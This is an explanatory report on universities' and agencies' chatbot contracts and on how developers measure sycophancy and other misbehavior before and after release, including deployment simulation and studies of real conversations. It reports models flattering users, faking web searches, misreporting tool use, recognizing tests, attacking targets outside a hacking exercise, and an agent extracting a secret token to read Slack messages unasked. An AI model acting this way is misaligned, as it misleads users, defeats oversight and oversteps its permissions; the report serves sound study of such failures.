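# What university and company chatbot deployments reveal about AI misbehavior, and what buyers can require of vendors

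## Chatbots bought for a whole institution

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its main rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All of them run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types. Most people started using these products through a free or paid personal account, but universities, government agencies and companies increasingly buy them in bulk. An institutional deployment is a chatbot or AI agent that an organization licenses for its students, staff or customers under one contract. An AI agent is a model that also takes actions, such as editing files or running code.

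The largest of these deployments gave several hundred thousand people access to one product. Institution-wide deployments produce a lot of ordinary use, such as writing essays and filling in forms, and this is where a model's bad habits cause harm. They also involve a buyer who signs a contract and can ask the vendor for things that an individual user cannot. How much these deployments teach about AI misbehavior, and how much a buyer can require, both depend partly on mundane details of what the institution has bought.

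### What an enterprise tier changes

Institutions usually buy an enterprise tier, which is a business or education version of a chatbot with its own workspace, administrators and data terms. OpenAI launched its education version, ChatGPT Edu, in May 2024, and Anthropic sells Claude Enterprise.

With a consumer account, each person signs up with any email address, chooses the settings, and has to find the one that stops the vendor from training future models on the conversations. In an enterprise tier, the institution handles most of this. The University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu soon to be available for eligible CU faculty* describes a typical setup. The university has five separate workspaces, one for each of its four campuses and one for the system office. Students and employees take a short training, then log in with a university email address and keep access for as long as they study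 or work there. They can build custom versions of the chatbot for a course and share them only within their own workspace.

Administrators control much of how an institution's chatbot is used. In *What is ChatGPT Edu*, the University of Maine System lists access, security, permissions and usage among the things it manages centrally. According to its *Claude Frequently Asked Questions*, the University of Chicago controls which outside services Claude can connect to. It has approved Slack and Dropbox but has left the Outlook connector, which is still in beta, switched off.

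The data terms differ too. Colorado's agreement prohibits OpenAI from training its language models on anything in the university's workspaces. At Chicago, Anthropic may use what people type only to provide the service to the university. These protections apply only inside the university's workspace. Washington University in St. Louis, for example, tells Claude users to check the workspace name on their screen because its agreement doesn't protect conversations elsewhere. A student using a personal account is covered only by the ordinary consumer terms.

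According to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), about 84% of the students who answered a survey at California State University said they used ChatGPT. Only about a quarter of those users said they used the version the university pays for, and the vast majority used the free one. The number of people a license covers, here half a million, is therefore a poor guide to how many conversations take place under it.

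When an institution buys a chatbot, the model seems to change much less than the access, packaging and data handling. In *Clemson to expand access to OpenAI in support of University's AI Initiative*, Clemson University describes ChatGPT Edu as free of advertising and managed by the institution, with higher usage limits, more privacy controls and wider access to OpenAI's most advanced models. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported that Claude Enterprise gives users all of Anthropic's active models. OpenAI calls ChatGPT Edu "customized for educational institutions", but the features it names are its latest models, security and pricing. Faculty who petitioned against the California State contract objected that nobody had designed or trained the product for education. If the consumer model tends to flatter users, the campus version very probably will too.

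### The main deals

California State University (CSU) is the largest public four-year university system in the United States. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff at CSU, and called it the largest implementation of ChatGPT by any single organization. CSU awarded the contract, worth about $17 million over 18 months, without competitive bids. CSU's chief information officer told NPR that OpenAI had offered the most cost-effective way to reach so many people.

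The rollout began more slowly than the announcement suggested. CSU paid roughly $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025, according to public records described in LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. It then paid another $15 million for 500,000 users from July 2025 to June 2026. In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year, as EdSource reported in *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI*. The renewal raises the limit to 675,000 users and lets students keep the product for up to a year after they graduate. CSU can also cancel each year with advance notice, which gives it a regular chance to ask for better terms.

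The University of California (UC), a separate system of ten campuses, announced its own agreement with OpenAI on November 19, 2026. It costs $1.2 million and runs for one year from December 1, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The announcement came three days after California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack its AI agents launched on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faculty leaders complained that UC had not properly consulted them. The agreement gives more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff access to ChatGPT Edu and the coding tool Codex, according to Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). It excludes UC's hospitals and clinics. The fee covers only the basic models, and more advanced ones require paid credits, sold at a 20% discount.

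The University of Colorado signed a three-year ChatGPT deal with OpenAI, renewable annually, at $2 million a year for up to 100,000 users. The system office pays for the first year, and after that each campus will decide how many licenses to fund, according to Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access*. A working group recommended OpenAI partly because ChatGPT was already the AI tool most people at the university used.

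The University of Maine System (2026) chose ChatGPT Edu for its first systemwide AI contract, a two-year agreement that took effect on July 1, 2026 and covers all faculty, staff and matriculated students. The Maine Monitor's *Maine public universities on verge of closing $1.39M deal* puts the price at $1.39 million for the full two years. The system pays for it from investment income, and use is optional.

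Chicago chose Anthropic instead, announcing in June 2026 that faculty and staff would get Claude Enterprise in July and students before the autumn quarter. The university has not published the price of the deal, but it charges heavier users $600 a year for a premium seat. The purchase also includes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, agents that can read, create and change files in folders a user selects, so their mistakes may include deleted files as well as bad answers. People who work with sensitive health data get a more limited, chat-only version.

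Governments buy the same way. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal executive agencies for $1 per agency for a year.

Dividing the annual fees by the number of people covered gives a rough comparison of the university deals whose size and price are both public:

| Buyer and period | Annual price | People covered | Price per person per year |
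|---|---|---|---|
| CSU, July 2025 to June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 |
| CSU, three years from July 2026 | $13 million | 675,000 | $19 |
| Colorado, three years from 2026 | $2 million | 100,000 | $20 |
| UC, December 2026 to December 2027 | $1.2 million | about 565,000 | $2 |

UC's figure is not quite comparable with the others, since the advanced models cost extra. Still, all four prices are far below what an institution pays when it buys licenses individually. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* lists a faculty or staff license at $144 a year, down from $240. A vendor can afford to charge less per person when it sells to a whole population, because many of those people will rarely log in.

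### Misbehavior in study and office work

Three kinds of misbehavior matter most in these settings. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a student pastes in a lab report whose data contradict its conclusion, says she is pleased with it, and asks for comments. A sycophantic reply would praise the clear structure and suggest a livelier title without mentioning the contradiction.

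Overreliance is accepting or depending on a model's output more than its reliability or the user's goals warrant. An office worker who forwards a chatbot's summary of a long contract without opening the contract relies too much on its accuracy. A computer science student at San José State told NPR that she had been using AI for coding "more as a crutch" and took this as a sign to stop. The code may well have worked, but she was depending on AI more than her goal of learning to write code warranted.

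Harmful advice is output that, if followed, would foreseeably hurt the user or someone else. It usually concerns medical, legal or crisis questions. For example, a chatbot might wrongly tell an international student that she can take a paid job off campus, leading her to break the terms of her visa. EdSource reported that some CSU faculty who opposed the renewal cited much graver allegations, made in California lawsuits, that ChatGPT use had led to suicide or psychological harm.

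A single exchange can involve flattery, overreliance and harmful advice at once. For example, somebody who has already decided to stop taking a prescribed drug asks a chatbot to confirm that this is sensible, gets the confirmation, and stops. But each problem takes different evidence to detect. A reader who knows the subject can spot the flattery in the reply about the lab report from the text alone. Overreliance depends on what a person does afterwards, so the conversation may not show it. Whether advice is harmful often depends on facts the user never typed, such as the kind of visa she holds.

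### Tests before release

Developers look for such behavior in pre-release evaluations, which are tests that the developer or an outside evaluator runs on a model before the public can use it. In a simple test for sycophancy, the developer collects several hundred factual questions with known answers and puts each to the model twice, first plainly and then with a message in which the user confidently states a wrong answer. A person or a second model grades the replies. The score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly the first time but abandons the right answer to the second time. The developer compares that share with the previous model's and decides whether to train further, add safeguards or release the model.

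The result is easy to repeat and to compare across models because every model answers the same questions, but it covers only those questions. Production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a released model, contains whatever people bring up, often in long exchanges that build on earlier ones.

An evaluation tests one model, but an institution buys a product whose model the vendor can replace. CSU's three-year subscription will almost certainly outlast the models it started with. People in the same deployment also don't all use the same model at a given time. Chicago reserves Anthropic's Fable 5 for people with premium seats, and at UC access depends on who has paid for credits. A reassuring test result for "the chatbot" may therefore apply to only some of a university's users.

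### Who could notice

If a deployed chatbot flatters students or gives them bad advice, four parties might find out: the vendor, the institution, the user and an outside researcher.

Every conversation passes through the vendor's system, so only the vendor can compare one model with the next across millions of exchanges. Enterprise terms somewhat limit what its staff can see. At Colorado, OpenAI's staff can generally see workspace content only for purposes such as resolving an incident, recovering data at a user's request or meeting a legal requirement. The vendor also has a commercial interest in what it chooses to publish.

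Users see the whole of their own exchanges and, unlike the vendor, learn what came of them. The student with the lab report, for example, eventually gets a grade. But a person enjoying praise will find it hard to notice that it is undeserved, and one user cannot tell whether an odd reply is a one-off or part of a pattern. Outside researchers can look for patterns and have less reason to distort what they find, but they have trouble getting material. They must obtain conversations from somebody who holds them or recruit people for an experiment.

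The institution looks promising because it has some of what each of the others lacks. Everyone in the workspace has logged in with a university identity, so the university could in principle link chatbot use to year of study or department. It also knows how many people had access and never had a problem. That number, which a collection of alarming screenshots lacks, is essential for estimating prevalence, the share of responses or conversations in which a behavior occurs.

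Campus use is also repetitive, which makes problems easier to detect. The same people use the chatbot term after term, long enough for slow effects such as growing dependence to appear. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem set in the same week, and their instructor has the right answers. Few other settings provide so many similar questions and someone qualified to mark the replies.

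Institutions also have existing duties to their students and employees. Universities run counseling services, academic advising and disability support, and employers are responsible for safety at work. A student misled by a chatbot may well end up in one of these university offices, even if nobody there asks about the chatbot. When Chicago's president, Paul Alivisatos, announced the Claude agreement, he wrote that the university "has a duty of care". He meant a duty to teach students how to think with and without machines, which is narrower than a duty to protect them from bad output. An anthropologist at San Francisco State urged CSU to accept the duty to protect students, arguing that a university implies a chatbot is safe to use by handing it out.

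Some institutions can even read the conversations. Chicago has tools that let a few administrators do so for a security investigation, a legal hold or a suspected breach of policy. Colorado does not monitor individual conversations but reserves the right to examine them in isolated cases. Chicago's listed purposes mostly concern users' conduct, and studying how the chatbot behaved toward users would need a different kind of permission.

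## How tests before release compare with real use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week. The update had gone through the usual checks, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem from the following week, describes what each check had shown.

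The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. After watching the early reactions over the weekend, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

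Before the launch, the model had generally done well in offline evaluations, in which it answers a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and measures how they rate and use it. Those users seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and they did not flag sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the model based on the evaluations and the A/B test. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting those results over its testers.

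None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Its A/B test results were always likely to look good, because a test that measures whether users like a model's replies will tend to count flattery as a success, so it can't reveal that training has made the model too eager to please. The same bias had probably entered the training, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

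OpenAI then started testing for sycophancy directly. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it graded replies for sycophancy and used the grades in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials on live traffic, its prevalence fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These figures are fairly close, so sycophancy doesn't seem especially hard to test for once a developer has decided to look. OpenAI didn't add tests for emotional dependence until October. The same card describes it as hard to measure, partly because it appeared to be rare.

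### Why the usual tests mispredict

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in the usual tests: they cover too few situations, their prompts are not typical of real use, and models can often recognize them as tests. The researchers work at OpenAI, so they could compare test results with private records of what happened after each release.

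Narrow test coverage let the GPT-4o update through. Developers write tests for the misbehavior they have thought of, and in early 2025 the tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some misbehavior is also too odd for anyone to expect. When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, nobody had a test for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had searched the web.

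The prompts are not typical of real use because developers deliberately choose hard ones. A good model passes easy tests almost every time, so it is hard to tell from them whether the next model is better. For its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, OpenAI therefore uses "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

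In data from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 produced prohibited harassment in response to 21% of the challenging prompts on that subject, but in only 63 of every 100,000 replies to real users. The test rate was about 330 times the real one. For sexual content it was about 60 times the real one, so a reader of the system card can't estimate real rates by dividing every test rate by the same number. Tests can also underestimate the real rate. GPT-5.4 never failed on the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, yet it helped with such requests in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

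### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by showing complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a real user or a test. In every group of ordinary tests, the copy classified at least 98.9% of the conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

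A model that can recognize a test when asked might never consider the possibility unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies, for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of cases in real traffic.

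The problem of models recognizing tests seems to be getting worse. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release in September 2026. At the highest reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo also cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

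A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it knows it is being watched, or worse because it decides that nothing in the test is real. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking challenges, and the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It also often considered that the whole environment might be fake. The institute could not tell how much this influenced the attacks, so it is unclear how well they predict the model's behavior on a real network.

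When GPT-5.2 misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with a school assignment. Coursework resembles a test because it is often written to test students. This doesn't establish that the model treats students differently from other people, but if evaluation awareness does change a model's replies, it is likely to do so on a campus.

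### Replaying real conversations

A test built from a random sample of ordinary conversations would avoid much of this trouble. Deployment simulation, which is based on this idea, takes real past conversations and regenerates the next reply with an unreleased model to predict how often that model will misbehave.

The researchers test the unreleased GPT-5.4 on a large random sample of messages from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, after software has removed account details and identifying information. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it. GPT-5.4 then writes its own answer. For example, if a man working on a cover letter with GPT-5.2 asked, four messages in, whether it was ready to send, GPT-5.4 would answer that question instead.

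An automated audit searches the new replies for types of misbehavior missing from the researchers' list, and the researchers add any that matter. They then write a grading instruction for each type and freeze it. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies the instructions to the new replies. The share of replies it flags in each category is the forecast.

After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model. If the instructions were allowed to change, the researchers could redefine a category, even unintentionally, until the predicted and observed rates matched. With the graded conversations, they can check whether they missed any type of misbehavior, whether each known type became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

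The study tracked 20 categories of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Eleven categories concern content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. Sycophancy is not among the 20, more than a year after the GPT-4o episode. The two nearest categories would not cover the praise for a bad lab report. One is emotional reliance, in which the model encourages harmful dependence on itself, and the other is a mental health category for replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

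The forecasts for GPT-5.4 deserve more weight than the others, which the researchers made in retrospect. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It improved its method after the release and registered a new set on April 20, the day before it looked at the real outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to launch.

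### How good the forecasts were

For a launch decision, it is most useful to know whether a misbehavior is about to become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and the challenging prompts predicted this in the nine categories where both methods apply. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%.

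Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, and only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. No version of GPT-5 produced extremist content in response to the challenging prompts, so that test could not detect three changes that occurred in real traffic. These account for half of its misses. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16, so the simulation still looks better, but by a smaller margin.

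The forecasts of actual rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so for a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. But overall, the simulation did not beat assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one, which takes much less work. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

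The table gives some of the categories that matter most for study and office work. The figures are flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming to have completed a task | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
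| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcing delusional beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The row for lying about tools is the strongest evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, while anyone assuming no change would have missed it. More generally, the simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate stayed about the same.

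The overall comparison also depends heavily on one category of misbehavior, invented facts. The scoring rule measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true, which gives common misbehavior more influence than rare misbehavior. Without that category, the simulation scores slightly better on average than the no-change assumption. An earlier version of the analysis favored the simulation until the researchers corrected the rate of invented facts for GPT-5.2, which they had copied down wrong.

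The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 but occurred at 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product, including the software that ran the model and the behavior of tools such as web search. The forecast was still far off when they simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations with GPT-5.4, so the change in what people were asking about could not be the main cause. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is mostly an engineering problem and probably a solvable one, but until it is solved, a low forecast for a behavior that involves tools is weak evidence that the behavior will be rare in real use.

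The audit for new types of misbehavior did better. Run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before the release, though the researchers checked this only afterwards. This is a single example, and the fault was fairly common. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages, and the company still relies on deliberately hostile testing for rare disasters.

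The forecast was for a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the real rate rose to two and a half times its previous level. This category matters more than its low numbers suggest, because a person may use the same chatbot for months. A simulation of single replies would also be expected to struggle here. The earlier messages in each prefix come from the old model, so the test can't show what happens when a new model is a little warmer in every reply and the user becomes warmer in return. The researchers also tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

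In the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week within one release than they changed from one release to the next. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what people used ChatGPT for may explain some of this. An institution that tests a chatbot carefully in the week it signs a contract would therefore learn less about the rest of the year than it might hope.

### Agents are harder to simulate

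Coding agents such as Codex, which the University of California has just bought along with ChatGPT, are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of files and services at that moment. Running an unreleased agent on the real systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. A third model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. When the simulating model had no extra help, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce.

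OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra, with 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to Codex. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's sessions, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one Astra session, a user asked the model to look into duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

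The simulation was less convincing this time. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. In the earlier chat study, GPT-5.2 had labeled simulated and real conversations as tests at nearly the same rate, 5.1% and 5.4%. Astra still had fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed awareness, which is somewhat reassuring. But OpenAI considers the result more useful for judging risk inside the company than for predicting how the agent will behave for customers, who use it differently.

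### What outsiders can do with public conversations

The simulation requires real conversations, and OpenAI's are private, so an outside researcher or a university testing a chatbot before buying it would have to get them elsewhere. One source is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing that their anonymized conversations could be published.

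Williams and colleagues reran their simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations in place of recent private ones, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance. WildChat could still expose faults peculiar to a new model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on these old conversations about as often as in real deployment.

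I'd expect worse results from old and rather thin data like this, and the weaknesses do show up in places.

About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain only one or two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Hardly any involve the long, tool-heavy work that people now give to agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to this work than in the other categories.

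Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full chain of thought, which the grader uses to tell a lie from an honest mistake. Without it, the average error in the categories involving dishonesty and similar conduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, though the increase was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts of hidden uncertainty became much less accurate. This category matters because a student who can't tell when a chatbot is guessing is likely to rely on it too much.

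Public conversations, unlike private ones, allow a comparison between vendors. Sheahan and Carroll put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also appear in results from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. GPT-5.4 may have favored OpenAI's models over its competitors'. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model barely changed the order, but that model could have the same bias. Still, a university with some technical staff could run a similar comparison with a judge of its own choosing, without a vendor's permission to see anybody's logs.

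### Whose conversations the study left out

Williams and colleagues studied only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Their main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and traffic through the API, which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The 92% and 1.5 times figures therefore describe consumer accounts and don't measure institutional use.

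The paper does not name ChatGPT Edu, but Edu conversations were almost certainly outside the sample too. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists Edu among the products whose data the company does not use by default "for training or improving our models", and California State's contract contains the same restriction. A privacy page that OpenAI updated in January 2026 also groups Edu with Enterprise as business data. Universities have good reason to value this restriction, but it also keeps their students out of the best available measurements of how the model behaves.

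The sample still includes many students. In a survey of California State students, most of those who said they used ChatGPT were on the free version, and their conversations were eligible unless they had switched off data sharing. This makes the consumer figures more relevant to a campus than the exclusions suggest. WildChat conversations from three years earlier could still predict most rates to within a factor of about three, so recent consumer conversations should give roughly the right order of magnitude for ordinary questions in an Edu workspace.

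Other exclusions matter more for academic and office work. For technical reasons, the researchers left out every conversation with a file attachment, such as a student's lab report or a contract that an office worker wants summarized. The researchers also covered only the Thinking models, which reason at length before they reply, and not the faster model that was ChatGPT's default in late 2025. A university that pays for basic access therefore can't assume that the same rates apply.

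OpenAI could fill part of this gap. Its enterprise privacy policy, as quoted by the tracking site ConductAtlas, allows it to run automated classifiers on business data for purposes that include understanding how people use its services. The policy treats the resulting labels as separate from the content. OpenAI could probably use these classifiers to count flagged replies in Edu workspaces and publish the rates without anyone reading a conversation. Having an unreleased model generate new replies to students' conversations would be harder to reconcile with a promise not to use their data to improve models, and a university would probably have to agree to it first.

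## What studies of real conversations have found

Deployment simulation predicts how a model will behave, but researchers can also classify real conversations after a release to check what happened. The largest such studies come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which hold the conversations, and mostly cover personal accounts. Outside researchers have much smaller collections, which students donated or submitted with coursework. Very few studies of either kind use conversations from a university or company workspace, and none of those few seems to have counted sycophancy.

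### Classifying conversations without reading them

Finding a problem that occurs once in a thousand conversations takes a very large sample. No staff could read that many conversations, and users would object if they tried. Anthropic addresses this with Clio, a tool that has language models read the conversations and shows researchers only totals and summaries. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer-account conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025.

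Their analysis had four steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight model, first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation against written definitions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Next, it wrote a short description of what the user and the chatbot had done. Finally, software grouped similar descriptions and a model summarized each group. From one summary, the researchers learned, without needing to see any of the messages, that about 50 people had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it.

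The drawback is that the results are hard to check. The researchers compared the classifier with human raters on a separate set of conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated every severe conversation as moderate would meet it. The first step also wrongly discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and the summaries sometimes misdescribed the conversations. Sharma and colleagues sensibly offer their figures as a broad picture rather than precise rates.

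### Sycophancy in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two risks were severe less often, but each was severe in more than one conversation in 10,000.

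Claude usually reinforced false beliefs by validating what the user already suspected, for example that colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them, and rarely by inventing things. In most groups of these conversations, the problem grew as the exchange went on, because the user asked for confirmation, got it, and built a larger theory on it. When people asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages, the problem usually stayed at the same level.

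Ordinary sycophancy counts as mild on the rating scale. Praise for a lab report whose data contradict its conclusion would probably count as mild too, so the 0.076% figure is of very little use for estimating how much flattery a typical student encounters.

The averages also hide large differences between topics. About 8% of Claude's conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. A university where most people use a chatbot for programming could therefore have a low average and still have a problem among students who ask it about a breakup or a diagnosis.

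Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy more directly. The company took a million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. It classified 9% of these conversations as sycophantic, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

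The 9% figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.076% figure, because it includes milder cases and covers only the 6% of conversations in which people wanted personal guidance. It comes to about 0.5% of all the conversations. That leaves out flattery about essays, code and business plans, so the full rate of sycophancy is almost certainly higher. The grading is also a weakness, because one Claude model judged others and might miss the kind of flattery it produces itself. Anthropic's staff checked a small number of its decisions by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

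Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Anthropic suggests that a model trained to be helpful and empathetic has trouble staying neutral under pressure when it has only one side of the story. The company wrote artificial conversations with the same kinds of pressure and used them to train its next models.

Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Like OpenAI's challenging prompts, this test shows improvement but doesn't measure how common sycophancy now is. Anthropic also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models.

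### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and how much a model update in October 2025 reduced poor replies. The test column in the table below is calculated from OpenAI's reported scores on its automated tests before and after the update.

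| Sign in the conversation | Users in a week | Messages | Fall in poor replies on tests | Fall in poor replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 94% | about 80% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 89% | 65% |

The first two columns describe users and do not measure misbehavior by the chatbot, because someone who mentions suicidal plans may get an excellent reply. OpenAI published how much the rate of poor replies fell but not the rate itself, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people in distress got a bad answer. In two of the three categories, the tests also suggested a larger improvement than real use did.

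OpenAI's figures for the same behavior are several times lower as a share of messages than as a share of users, even though the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs. For a university, the share of users is more useful. If 100,000 people used a campus chatbot in a given week and resembled ChatGPT's users in general, about 150 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The real number could be lower, because students may prefer to discuss such things on a personal account. OpenAI doesn't report separate figures by account type.

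Rare events are also hard to count accurately. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in a thousand would add about 100 false alarms to those 50. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Even clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

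### Coursework and dependence

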